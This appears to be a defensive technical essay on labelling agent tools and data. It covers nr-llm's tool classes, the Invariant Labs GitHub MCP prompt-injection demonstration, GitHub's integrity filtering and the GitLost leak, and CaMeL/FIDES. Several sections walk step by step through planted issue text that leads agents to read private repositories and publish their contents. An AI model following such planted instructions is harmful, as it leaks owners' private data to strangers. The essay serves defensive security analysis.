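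The last row matters most over time, because people keep adding tools and do not always classify them. A control fails closed if it blocks access when something is missing or broken, and fails open if it allows access. nr-llm's original list of forbidden names failed open, since it let through any name the developers had not thought of. Its class rule fails closed, because it treats an unclassified tool as the most sensitive kind.

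Netresearch's setting for the ceiling has two modes. `enforce` removes a tool above the ceiling, and `observe` logs the problem but still offers the tool. In the first version, any value other than the exact word `enforce` failed open, so an administrator who typed `enforced` would get only logging while believing the ceiling was on. Netresearch's *ADR-113* (2026) reversed this three days after the original decision, so that only `observe` relaxes the rule. On the same date, Netresearch's *ADR-115* (2026) made `enforce` the default for new installations.

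Netresearch wrote an upgrade step to keep existing websites in `observe` mode so that their working tools would not disappear. But TYPO3 can save the new default before an administrator runs that step, and the step then treats that default as the administrator's choice. Netresearch's *Effective policy* warns that such a site may have been removing tools from every run since the update, with no error that a user would see. When a control silently blocks tools like this, an administrator can spend a day looking for the cause, and the quickest fix is to turn the control off. The product records every tool that the ceiling removes, so an administrator can look up which setups to change.

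Tools from MCP servers arrive with no group and no class, so nr-llm's strict default ranked them `secretAdjacent`. Netresearch's *ADR-116* (2026) observes that they would then never run with a hosted model. The company decided that an administrator must declare a class for each server. This departs from the principle that classes live in code, but an outside company's code cannot contain nr-llm's classes, and a server that classified itself could choose whatever class suited its owner. Under the current rules in Netresearch's *MCP servers*, a server with no declared class supplies no tools, and imported tools stay switched off until an administrator enables them one by one.

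Netresearch made the opposite choice for the prepared texts that administrators attach to prompts. Its *ADR-144* (2026) applies the same six classes to these texts, so an administrator can stop a confidential one from reaching an outside provider, but a text with no class is unrestricted. The company explains that the texts had been in use for months, and that refusing them would have broken working websites because of a missing label that nobody had been asked to add. A strict default causes less disruption when a capability is new and nobody depends on it yet.

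Microsoft's default is harder to judge. An unsorted connector normally joins the non-business group. This is safe for a connector to a new outside service, because no agent can pass it business data, but unsafe for a connector to a new store of patient records, because an agent can now combine those records with the weather service. Many organisations block the whole non-business group, which is safe in both cases but also blocks every harmless connector in the group.

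The cautious way to label an unknown tool is to treat its results as highly sensitive and allow it to receive only public data. Under the clinic's rules, a tool with both labels would be almost useless, because after one call the agent's context would be too sensitive for the agent to call it again. Refusing unclassified tools outright has nearly the same effect and is much easier to explain to staff, which is a good argument for how nr-llm treats MCP servers and AWS treats unregistered tools.

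### Too coarse, or too many to maintain?

One objection to all three schemes is that per-tool data classes are either too crude to be useful or too much work to keep up to date.

A team that writes its own tools can classify them with fairly few decisions. Deciding tool by tool whether nr-llm's original 41 tools may run in each of four zones would take 164 decisions. Netresearch instead set a default class for each group of tools, made seven exceptions and fixed four ceilings. A new tool in an existing group needs a decision only if the group's class is wrong for it. There were still only seven exceptions when nr-llm had 46 tools. According to Netresearch's package listing, on 2 December 2026 the extension had 49 read-only tools and 23 that change the site, in ten groups.

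Reviews like those AWS recommends take more work. An organisation with 50 tools and reviews that expire after six months would carry out 100 reviews a year, or about two a week, not counting updates. Many organisations will review their dozen most sensitive tools properly and renew the rest without checking them. MCP servers add to the work whenever they change their tool lists. nr-llm limits that work by assigning one class to the whole server, which is even cruder.

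The stronger part of the objection is that classifying tools by group is crude. nr-llm gives each group the class of its most sensitive plausible member. Its `system` group includes a tool that reads environment variables and another that reports software version numbers, without file paths or server names. Unless the version tool is one of the seven exceptions, an outside model can't use it, even though it is harmless, because it shares a group with the more sensitive tool.

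Developers can often fix this by splitting a tool. nr-llm has two versions of its environment-variable tool, one that hides the values of variables with secret-looking names and one that shows everything, and it does the same for the PHP configuration and the list of users. The split works because developers could identify the sensitive fields in advance, although the restricted environment-variable tool still depends on recognising a secret by its name.

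A tool's class cannot account for what an editor types. Text returned by nr-llm's page reader has the same class whether it is an opening-hours notice or news of an unannounced merger. Netresearch acknowledges a similar limit for its prepared texts, since one labelled public may contain a password, and relies on a separate scanner to find it. The problem is greater for tools that span several classes, such as outgoing email.

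Data classes are still worth having despite these problems. nr-llm had detailed lists of forbidden names and still offered environment variables and error messages to outside companies' models, which even a two-level scale would have prevented. One label per tool is adequate when the tool's results are nearly always of one kind, as with a weather service or a patient database. When a source mixes kinds, an administrator has to choose between withholding harmless results and releasing sensitive ones, unless software labels each result separately as it arrives.

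## A public GitHub issue that opened private repositories

In May 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, demonstrated a risk of using one set of tools for both public and private data. Its researchers Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub is a website where many programmers store and share code in repositories, which their owners can make public or private. Anyone with an account can post an issue, usually a bug report, in a public repository.

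The GitHub MCP server lets an agent read files and issues and submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's files. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, it works through the user's own account, so the agent can also reach the user's private repositories.

### From a bug report to a published salary

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a test account that had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones for personal projects. The researchers connected the GitHub server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, running Claude 4 Opus. As the attacker, they posted an issue in the Pacman repository that was worded as a suggestion for giving the author more credit but included a request for details from the author's other repositories. Then, as the owner, they asked the agent to look at the project's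 open issues.

The agent read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found in them into a pull request to the Pacman project. Anyone could then read the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

| Step | Agent's context afterwards | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider posts the issue | No session yet | Nothing, because public issues are open to everyone |
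| The owner asks about open issues | Public, trusted | Nothing, because the request is legitimate |
| The agent reads the issue | Public, untrusted | A filter that hides posts by outsiders |
| The agent reads the private repositories | Private, untrusted | A token for the Pacman repository only, or a rule that an untrusted context cannot open private data |
| The agent submits the pull request | Private, untrusted | A rule against writing private data to a public place |

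A zone boundary could have blocked either of the last two steps, the private read or the pull request. Blocking the private read is safer because the agent then has no private data to leak. Blocking only the pull request is more convenient because the agent could still use private code to answer the owner in the chat, but the organisation then has to find and close every other way data could leave the session.

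Nobody compromised the server, and Invariant Labs stressed that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server. The checks that the NSA recommends for new tools would not have helped either, because the server came from GitHub and the owner had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one.

Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, so the user could have stopped the attack. An owner who had asked about a public game might well have refused a request to open a private repository. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP with no obvious fix*.

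### The class belongs to the repository

Giving the server a data class under any of the three schemes in the previous section would not have caught this leak. nr-llm compares a tool's class with the model provider, but the data did not leak through the provider. Microsoft's connector groups keep two connectors apart, but this leak involved only one. AWS's registry could have approved the server and correctly recorded that it handles private data without stopping the leak.

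The same tool can read public code on one call and private code on the next, depending on the repository named in the call's arguments. Labeling the tool public is wrong when it reads private code, and labeling it private stops an agent that reads a public issue from replying to it. A fixed label doesn't work for the tool that submits pull requests either, because what it may safely receive depends on who can read the destination repository. Software therefore has to classify each call from its arguments. AWS policies can test a call's parameters, so a customer could do a simple version of this by permitting only listed repositories.

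GitHub has since written labelling rules of this kind, which appear on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language. A file from a public repository is labelled public and untrusted, because outsiders can contribute to it through pull requests. A file from a private repository is labelled private and trusted, because only collaborators can change it. Issue text is always labelled untrusted, even in a private repository.

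The repository's visibility is not always enough to label its data. GitHub's rules label draft releases and unpublished security advisories private even in a public repository, since the advisories describe flaws that outsiders should not yet know about. If a search matches several repositories and any of them is private, the whole result is labeled private.

### Three ways to separate the repositories

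Users can restrict which repositories an agent reaches without waiting for labels. The simplest method is a separate access token for each repository. GitHub checks the token on every request, so a planted instruction cannot widen the agent's access. In the demonstration, an agent with a token for only the Pacman repository could not have read the private ones. However, someone has to create, store and renew all these tokens, and Invariant Labs objects that fixed permissions often prevent agents from doing useful work.

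Invariant Labs instead proposed a limit of one repository per session. Its product sits between the agent and the server and blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls in the session. The user can keep a single broad token and choose a different repository each session. The rule also blocks harmless work across two public repositories. Search tools need special handling because they take a free-text query and may have no repository argument to compare. Otherwise, an agent could search the owner's private code without naming a second repository.

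A third option is to run two agents, one with a token for public repositories and the other with a token for private ones. Each can work across several repositories of its kind, which suits a company with dozens of them. The private agent could still copy one client's code into another client's repository, so a firm with several clients would need a separate private agent for each. Some tasks also involve both kinds of repository. If a public bug report concerns a fault in a private library, a developer has to pass the report to the private agent in a restricted form, much as the clinic passed on only a request type and a patient number.

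| | Who enforces it | Work it prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token per repository | GitHub | Any task that needs two repositories | Private items inside a public repository |
| One repository per session | Software between agent and server | Any task that needs two repositories | The same, plus searches across repositories |
| Separate public and private agents | GitHub, through each agent's token | Tasks that mix public and private | The same as a token per repository, plus leaks between private repositories |

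The "private items" in the last column are the draft releases and unpublished advisories. Suppose the owner of the Pacman game gives the agent a token that covers only that repository but lets it read security advisories. An attacker could then plant an issue telling the agent to post the details of an unfixed flaw as a comment, and the agent could do so without accessing any other repository.

None of the three fixes controls tools outside GitHub. An agent with access to private code that can also browse the web can still follow an instruction planted in a page and send that code out in a web request. A narrow token is the best starting point for most users because GitHub enforces it whatever the agent does. The other two methods can then handle work that needs more than one repository.

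### What GitHub changed, and whether it holds

GitHub's first relevant change came in August 2025, when it began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted server and blocking calls that contain secrets (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's documentation, the block is still on by default, and users can override it. The scan is designed to recognise tokens, keys and credentials, so it would not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad.

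In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter that removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests. The filter is also on by default, but the text in the demonstration was visible to anyone who opened the issue. The same release introduced lockdown mode, which withholds content in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the repository.

Lockdown mode comes closer to stopping the attack, but users still had to switch it on in the June 2026 version that GitHub (2026) describes. The documentation lists the operations it covers, including reading a single issue and its comments, but the list omits the tool that lists a repository's issues. The agent in the demonstration worked through such a list, and GitHub's own labelling rules treat that tool's results as text an attacker can control. Lockdown mode also hides bug reports from strangers, which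 people who maintain public software often want an agent to sort.

Lockdown mode has also had flaws. Before version 1.0.3, incorrect permission checks could let a malicious user's text past the filter, according to the security company Aikido (2026). Another flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), affected the mode on servers with several users, because the server kept using the first user's connection for everyone. GitHub fixed it in version 1.1.2.

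Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of the server with lockdown on and off. The tester requested an outsider's issue from a repository that the tester did not control. With lockdown off, the server returned the full text. With it on, the server refused, but it also refused to return an issue by someone who was probably a maintainer. The tester's token did not have permission to look up who could change the repository, so the check failed and the server withheld everything. Failing this way is safe, but it makes the mode of little use for reading other people's projects.

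The labels are the most promising change. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) documents them in the server's code by the release of 11 May 2026. They do not block anything themselves, so a separate program has to read them and refuse unsafe calls. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describes one such program in *Information-flow control*, an experimental setting in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. The program keeps one label for the agent's whole context and stops the agent from posting in public if that context is both private and untrusted. It does not interrupt work that stays entirely in public or entirely in private repositories. The user has to turn the feature on, and it does not yet cover every GitHub tool or any MCP server other than GitHub's.

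With default settings and a broad token, an agent can therefore still read a stranger's issue, open a private repository and post publicly in one session. The attack's success now depends mainly on the model and on whether anyone reads the approval requests.

Some users lack even these protections. Coding agents still install an archived GitHub server that Anthropic once published as an example, apparently because its name was in the models' training data. It was downloaded 185,239 times in one week, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026), and its maintainers will not issue security updates. GitHub has also built an integrity filter for a separate product, in which Levi's *GitLost* reported a similar leak. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the filter.

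### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

The Pacman agent could read text written by a stranger, read private data, and send information to a place the stranger could see. These abilities are dangerous together, and the programmer Simon Willison named the combination the "lethal trifecta". He applied the name to this case in *GitHub MCP Exploited* and defined it more fully three weeks later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Invariant Labs uses the term "toxic agent flow" for the sequence of tool calls that a planted instruction sets off.

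Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. The ability to send data out is the hardest to remove, because a tool that has it may not look like it sends anything. Willison notes that a tool can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's address, or by producing a link for the user to click. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026) describes a case called ForcedLeak, in which an attacker put instructions into a Salesforce web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked the company's agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the address of an image.

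Willison advises users who mix tools from different sources to avoid the combination, and he distrusts products that claim to catch, say, 95% of attacks. Under Microsoft's less strict labels, an agent may have all three abilities but can no longer post publicly once its context is both private and untrusted. Avoiding the combination is easier to verify, because an administrator only has to check the agent's list of tools, whereas labels have to be correct throughout the session. Neither approach addresses integrity failures that leak no secret, such as the payment to the wrong account.

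### How common the combination is

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how often MCP servers supply tools that can bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. They gathered 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public directories and one open-source list. A language model judged each tool by its description, and three reviewers checked its answers, which left 5,666 suspect tools. The researchers then had an agent run these tools with planted test data, and confirmed at least one of the abilities in 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools gathered. The confirmed tools came from 370 servers.

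Only two of the 1,360 servers had all three abilities, as GitHub's does, but most users connect several servers. In the sample, 128 servers could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Ten servers chosen at random would together have all three abilities about one time in five. Real users do not choose at random, and the web, their own files and their email are among the first things many people want an agent to use.

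Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools to test whether such combinations leak private data. Nine chains combined tools from different servers, and one used a single server for Microsoft 365. For each chain, they planted instructions in a page or message, then ran the chain ten times in Cursor, a programming application, with approval requests turned off. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once, and the attacks succeeded in 36 of the 100 runs. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which the model had little reason to use together.

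The choice of model made a much larger difference. The researchers tested one chain of tools (a web reader, a file reader and Gmail) in five applications with three styles of planted text. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 runs, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The planted text was not tailored to either of those two models, so a more determined attacker might still succeed against them.

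The company Noma Security reported in 2026 on its examination of hundreds of popular MCP servers and Skills, which are files of instructions for agents. According to Help Net Security, half of the MCP servers that could communicate externally also had untrusted input and access to sensitive data in the same set of tools. The equivalent figure from Zhao and colleagues is much lower, at 2 of 96, or about 2%. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026) adds that 76% of the servers Noma found in organisations had high-risk capabilities.

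Part of the gap probably comes from which servers each group counted. Zhao and colleagues included only servers that start with a single standard command, which would exclude GitHub's own server. About 30% of the servers they included needed accounts they could not easily open, and they counted an ability only after seeing it work. Their 2% is probably too low for the large business services that organisations connect, such as email suites and customer databases. Noma looked at popular servers, which tend to do more, but it also sells protection against the risks it was counting. Both studies counted servers, but an organisation needs to know what each of its agents can do with all its servers together.

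## GitHub's filter on what its agents may read, and the GitLost leak

The labels in GitHub's MCP server block nothing until another program acts on them. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product, both labels an issue and controls whether the agent may read it. The product runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, which starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. A repository's maintainer writes the agent's task in plain English and chooses the event that starts it, such as a new issue. GitHub previewed the product from February 2026 and made it generally available on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

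These agents often run with nobody watching, so no user can refuse a suspicious tool call the way the owner of the Pacman game could have. In a public repository, any stranger can also write text for the agent to read. GitHub therefore uses integrity filtering, which removes items from untrusted authors before the model sees them. This applies the NSA's advice that a privileged model should not blindly accept outside data.

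The filter judges an item by who wrote it and whether a maintainer has vouched for it, not by whether its wording looks malicious. GitHub Next, the company's research group, considers wording a weak basis for filtering because attackers can rephrase an instruction or split it across several fields. Maintainers who respond with stricter scanning end up blocking harmless posts.

### Five levels of trust

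The filter gives every issue, comment, pull request and commit one of five levels, which the documentation from GitHub defines as follows.

| Level | What receives it |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Pull requests that a maintainer has merged, and commits on the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Items by the owner, members and collaborators; pull requests that do not come from an outsider's copy of the code; everything in a private repository; trusted bots |
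| `unapproved` | Items by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| `none` | Items by people with no history |
| `blocked` | Anything by an account that the maintainers have blocked |

A workflow's author sets a minimum integrity level, `min-integrity`, and the agent sees only items at or above it. If the author doesn't set one, public repositories default to `approved` and private repositories have no filter.

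GitHub ranks an outsider's merged code above a maintainer's comment because it counts the merge as an endorsement. That is reasonable if reviewers read what they merge, including comments in the code, which could contain instructions to an agent without affecting the program.

The rule for private repositories is looser. If a company's support system copies customers' emails into private issues, the filter gives a stranger's text the same level as a colleague's. GitHub's MCP server, by contrast, labels issue text untrusted even in a private repository.

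### Raising or lowering an item's level

Maintainers can override an author's level. The gateway, the program through which the agent's tool calls pass, applies the first rule that matches:

```
function level(item):
    base = level from author, merge status and repository
    if author is in blocked-users:    return blocked
    if item has a refusal label:      return none
    if author is in trusted-users:    return max(base, approved)
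    if item has an approval label:    return max(base, approved)
    return base
```

The trusted list can include a contractor whom GitHub would class as an outsider. A maintainer who has read a stranger's bug report can attach an approval label to that one item. If an item carries both approval and refusal labels, the refusal applies, and blocking overrides everything else. Approval never raises an item above `approved`, so a workflow with a minimum of `merged` can read an outsider's change only after someone merges it.

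Maintainers can also turn on an option that lets emoji reactions change an item's level. A thumbs-up from someone at the `approved` level raises an item to `approved`, and a thumbs-down drops it to `none`, even if another maintainer has endorsed it. This lets maintainers judge individual comments in a long thread.

Approval labels have two weaknesses. Under the rules above, an issue stays approved while it has the label, even if its author edits the text after the maintainer has read it. Agents can also apply labels if a workflow allows it. GitHub Next uses `triaged` as an example of an approval label, and a triage agent might well add a label with that name. An attacker who hijacked that agent could get their own issue approved for the next agent to read. Maintainers should therefore reserve one label for approval and prevent agents from applying it.

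### What the gateway removes

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the product's security as of March. The agent runs in its own container, a sealed-off environment with restricted internet access. It reaches MCP tools only through the gateway, which runs in a separate container and launches the MCP servers.

When the agent asks for a list of issues, the gateway forwards the request, checks each returned item and removes those below the minimum. The model never receives the text of a removed item, so it can't follow instructions in it, but it also isn't told that anything is missing. If a project has 40 open issues and outsiders wrote 25 of them, an agent limited to `approved` items sees 15 and might report that there are only 15. The gateway logs each removal with the tool, the author and the reason, so a maintainer can find the other 25.

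Workflows often run ordinary commands to collect material for the agent before it starts. A proxy filters these commands by minimum level and permitted repositories, but GitHub notes that the proxy does not apply the labels or the lists of blocked and trusted users. In a spam-detection workflow with a minimum of `none`, a setup command could therefore fetch a blocked account's posts and save them where the agent can read them.

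### The rules as relations between sets

Behind the five levels is a general method called decentralized information flow control. Each agent and each piece of data has two sets of tags, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Write C(x) for the secrecy tags of x and I(x) for its integrity tags. For an agent *s* and an item or destination *o*, GitHub Next gives these rules:

- *s* may read *o* only if C(o) ⊆ C(s) and I(o) ⊇ I(s).
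- *s* may write to *o* only if C(o) ⊇ C(s) and I(o) ⊆ I(s).

These are the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules, with sets in place of levels. Sets can keep customer A's files apart from customer B's because neither {A} nor {B} contains the other. Categories do the same in Bell and LaPadula's full model.

Suppose a company has a public repository for its web app and a private one for billing, and a first-time contributor opens an issue about a crash in the web app. N, U, A and M stand for the integrity tags `none`, `unapproved`, `approved` and `merged`. The levels are cumulative, so an approved item has the tags {N, U, A}. The issue is public and unapproved, so its secrecy set is empty and its integrity set is {N, U}. The agent's secrecy set is also empty, and its minimum integrity level is `approved`, or {N, U, A}.

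| What the agent tries to do | Secrecy | Integrity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | ∅ ⊆ ∅ holds | {N, U} ⊇ {N, U, A} fails | Gateway removes it |
| Read it after a maintainer adds an approval label | ∅ ⊆ ∅ holds | {N, U, A} ⊇ {N, U, A} holds | Allowed |
| Comment on the approved issue | ∅ ⊇ ∅ holds | {N, U, A} ⊆ {N, U, A} holds | Allowed |
| Change the main branch directly | ∅ ⊇ ∅ holds | {N, U, A, M} ⊆ {N, U, A} fails | Refused |
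| Read a file in the billing repository | {billing} ⊆ ∅ fails | {N, U, A} ⊇ {N, U, A} holds | Refused |

The agent can still propose a change to the main branch in a pull request, which a maintainer then has to merge.

If the company adds `billing` to the agent's secrecy set, the agent may read the billing file but may no longer comment on the public issue, because the issue's secrecy set is empty and so doesn't contain `billing`. The agent is barred from commenting even before it opens the file, since the tag must be in its set before the read. Copilot CLI's experimental setting is more permissive here, because its label changes only after the agent has read something private.

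A component called a guard handles the part that requires knowledge of GitHub. It turns the details of each call and its result into tags, for example by treating a collaborator's review comment as `approved`. A small program called the reference monitor then compares the sets of tags as shown in the table. The monitor needs no knowledge of GitHub because it only checks whether a string such as `approved:myorg/web-app` appears in another set.

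This split makes the system easier to extend. To cover the issue tracker Jira, developers would write a guard that handles Jira's users and projects and leave the monitor unchanged. The monitor is also easier to check thoroughly because it is a small program that only compares sets. However, it cannot detect a wrong tag. If the guard marks a customer's email as `approved` because it sits in a private repository, the monitor will apply the rules for approved data to that email.

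### Limits on what an agent may write

GitHub pairs the filter with safe outputs, a system that restricts what the agent can change. By default, the agent has only read permission. To post a comment or open a pull request, it submits a proposal, and a separate job with write permission validates it and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes this as separating untrusted reasoning from trusted execution. According to GitHub's *Example*, a guide for open-source maintainers, the workflow's author has to declare every permitted type of change, and GitHub blocks the rest.

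Rojas reports that another job scans the proposals for threats before they are carried out, and that the workflow's author can require a person to approve them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protection does not cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or use custom jobs, so an organisation has to check how its people have configured each workflow.

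Safe outputs restrict the kind of action an agent can take much more tightly than the content of that action. An agent allowed only to post one comment can't delete code, but it can put anything it has read into that comment. The clinic's `send_bill` tool was safer because ordinary code wrote the message. A workflow that answers questions about bugs can't easily work that way because its answers have to be free text.

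GitHub had warned in its March description of the product that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi, who leads research at Noma Security, published a demonstration of such a leak, which the company named GitLost. His test workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, public and private.

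The issue looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting and included a short list of questions, one of which asked about a file in a private repository. After the issue was assigned, the agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from both the public and the private repository, then posted the contents of both in a comment that anyone could read.

Levi tried several wordings and reports that one linking word, which made the request look like a continuation of the task, led the model to answer where it should have refused. GitHub's scan of proposed outputs did not stop the comment either, but the private README held little more than the project's name and nothing that looked like a secret. The scan might have caught a file full of passwords. Levi's published run shows that the leak was possible, but not how often such an attack would succeed.

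The attack needed the same three abilities as the 2025 leak through GitHub's MCP server. This time, the agent ran automatically, so the attacker did not have to wait for the owner to ask about open issues. Someone or something still had to assign the issue.

### Whether the filter was on

Integrity filtering was part of the product by then. In its June announcement, GitHub (2026) stated that agents read GitHub content according to the filter's rules. The compiled workflow that Levi published includes the filter but leaves the minimum level and the permitted repositories to be filled in at run time. Because the repository was public, GitHub's documented default would have set the minimum to `approved`, which should have blocked a stranger's issue.

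The issue could have reached the model in at least two ways with the filter working as designed. If the account that posted it belonged to the repository's owner or a collaborator, as it might in a researcher's own test, the filter would have counted the issue as `approved`. The test would then be little evidence of how the filter handles issues from strangers.

The other possibility is that the issue never went through the gateway. GitHub describes the filter as acting on the results of tool calls. If a workflow copies the text of the issue that started it straight into the model's instructions, there is no tool call to intercept. GitHub's guide for maintainers suggests broader protection, in which the filter removes untrusted authors' content from the context before the run starts. It's unclear from these descriptions whether the starting issue is always filtered, so a maintainer should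 test it with an outside account. Assigning an issue does not raise its level under the published rules.

Even a perfectly working integrity filter would have let the agent read the private README. Everything in a private repository is at least `approved`, and by default the agent may read every repository its credentials can reach. The filter is meant to keep untrusted text away from the agent, and the README was trusted. The secrecy half of the write rule would have blocked the comment, but GitHub Next had said that the product tracked secrecy without enforcing it and so could not prevent leaks between repositories.

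### Whose fault it was

Several developers objected that GitLost was not a flaw in GitHub's product. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner supplies an access token that covers them. The permissions in Levi's workflow file covered only its own repository, so the wider access came from a credential the researchers had added. His critics pointed out that GitHub tells users in its documentation to grant access to as few repositories as possible.

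In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi says earlier prompt injections mainly changed what an agent said, while GitLost changes what the agent does with its permissions. He calls the agent "a credentialed actor" inside the organisation, with access to repositories that the attacker can't read. The attacker only needs to be able to open a public issue.

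The critics are right that the researchers created the dangerous condition, but demonstrating the leak required it. The wider risk depends on how many organisations have the same setup, and a single broad token is the convenient choice. GitHub's filter already had a setting that restricted an agent to public repositories, but the default was `all`. Making the narrower setting the default for workflows in public repositories would have stopped this leak without any change to the model.

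On Hacker News, a reader of Levi's report proposed that an agent should have no permission that the person it is serving lacks. An agent that answers strangers' issues could then read only what strangers can read. This rule is easy to apply when the person asking also receives the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks that mix public and private repositories, because a useful answer may depend on code that the person who filed the issue isn't allowed to see.

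### GitHub's response, and what it enforces now

GitHub knew that Noma, Levi's company, planned to publish, but it did not respond to questions from the news site The Register. Noma had suggested a warning in the documentation about sharing credentials between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the story appeared. Three days after publication, there was still no code fix.

Soon afterwards, on 12 July, GitHub merged *feat* (2026), which lets workflow authors opt out of a restriction on moving data from private to public places. The opt-out implies that the restriction was on by default, and the change describes two defaults that it can relax. One is an override that appears to limit the agent to public repositories, and the other is a check on the visibility of the place the agent writes to. The change relies on version 1.15.0 of the gateway's specification. Version 1.14.0, published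 as GitHub's *MCP Gateway Specification*, lists neither setting among its options.

An author can switch off both protections with `private-to-public-flows: allow`, or exempt particular servers from only the visibility check. In strict mode, the compiler rejects the full opt-out but still accepts a list of exempt servers.

So GitHub now seems to enforce a form of the secrecy rule, at least for the route GitLost used, and the GitHub Next article describing secrecy as unenforced is probably out of date on this point. The description of the change does not mention GitLost. Repeating Levi's test with the new defaults would give better evidence than the code change alone. According to Rojas, the general release in October also added enclaves, isolated environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

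Older workflows may not have the new protection. GitHub compiles each plain-English workflow into a separate file, and Levi's compiled file named an exact version of the GitHub MCP server. A team that compiled its workflows before July should update the software, recompile the workflows, check for the opt-out and limit what its tokens can access.

### What the filter hides, and whom it keeps trusting

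Like lockdown mode, the default minimum hides strangers' bug reports from the agent, even serious ones, because reports from people with no history with the project get the level `none`. GitHub and GitHub Next recommend different minimums for different jobs.

| Workflow | Suggested minimum | What the agent does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing or changing code | `merged` or `approved` | Outsiders' unreviewed proposals |
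| Updating documentation | `approved` | Corrections suggested by outsiders |
| Sorting community issues | `unapproved` | Reports from people with no history |
| Detecting spam | `none` | Only posts by blocked accounts |

A minimum of `unapproved` protects only weakly against a patient attacker, because it admits content from first-time contributors. At `none`, the filter hardly protects the agent, and GitHub advises that a person review the output before anyone applies it.

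Maintainers can keep the stricter default and approve good reports by hand. If a project receives 30 outside reports a day, reviewing them at half a minute each would take a maintainer about 15 minutes, and the project would lose some of the benefit of having an agent sort them. The maintainer would also have to spot the malicious ones. The GitLost issue resembled an ordinary business request, so someone approving reports quickly might have let it through.

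If secrecy rules reliably keep private data out of public replies, a project can let its triage agent read more strangers' posts. A hijacked agent could still mislabel issues or post nonsense, but maintainers can undo both, whereas they can't take back a private file once someone has copied it. Without secrecy rules, the project has to rely on the integrity filter to prevent leaks, so it needs a much stricter minimum.

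The filter also doesn't protect against an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account. GitHub Next acknowledges that everything the attacker posts from it is still `approved`. Once someone notices, a security team can add the account to a central list that blocks it in every workflow at once. Blocking overrides every other rule, so it also hides the real maintainer's earlier issues and comments from the agents.

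A trusted bot can include a stranger's text in its pull requests without anyone taking over an account. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating a project's outside code, is on the built-in trusted list, and its pull requests usually quote the release notes of the package it updates. The package's author wrote those notes, but the filter treats the whole pull request as `approved`. Maintainers can add bots to the trusted list but can't remove the built-in ones. They can put a refusal label on a pull request, which lowers it to `none`, or block the bot, which hides all its pull requests from the agent.

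## CaMeL and FIDES: keeping untrusted data from steering a privileged model

GitHub's filter protects an agent by withholding strangers' posts, so the agent also loses anything useful in them. Two research designs let an agent work with a stranger's text while preventing that text from determining the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, 2025) presents CaMeL, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES. Both designs turn the NSA's advice about privileged models into rules that software can enforce, but they leave the agent unable to finish some ordinary tasks.

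### One model plans, another reads

CaMeL and FIDES build on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads that text but has no tools, so a planted instruction that hijacks it can only corrupt its answer. The privileged model refers to each answer by a name, such as `summary_1`, and can pass it to a tool without seeing its contents.

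In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program from the user's request before any tool runs. An interpreter then executes the program, calling the tool-less model whenever it needs to extract something from untrusted text. An instruction planted in that text cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished the program before any of the text arrived.

This protects the choice of tools but not the values passed to them, such as the account number on the altered invoice. CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches a record to every value. According to Girrens and Wang, the record contains the value's origin and the people who may receive it, and the interpreter checks each tool's own policy before calling it. A payment policy could require the account number to come from the user or the company's supplier list. Such policies can express more than a comparison of levels can, but the protection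 depends on how well someone has written the policy for each tool.

FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the privileged model chooses one tool call at a time. The model's context carries an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read everything in the context. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a text that draws on both.

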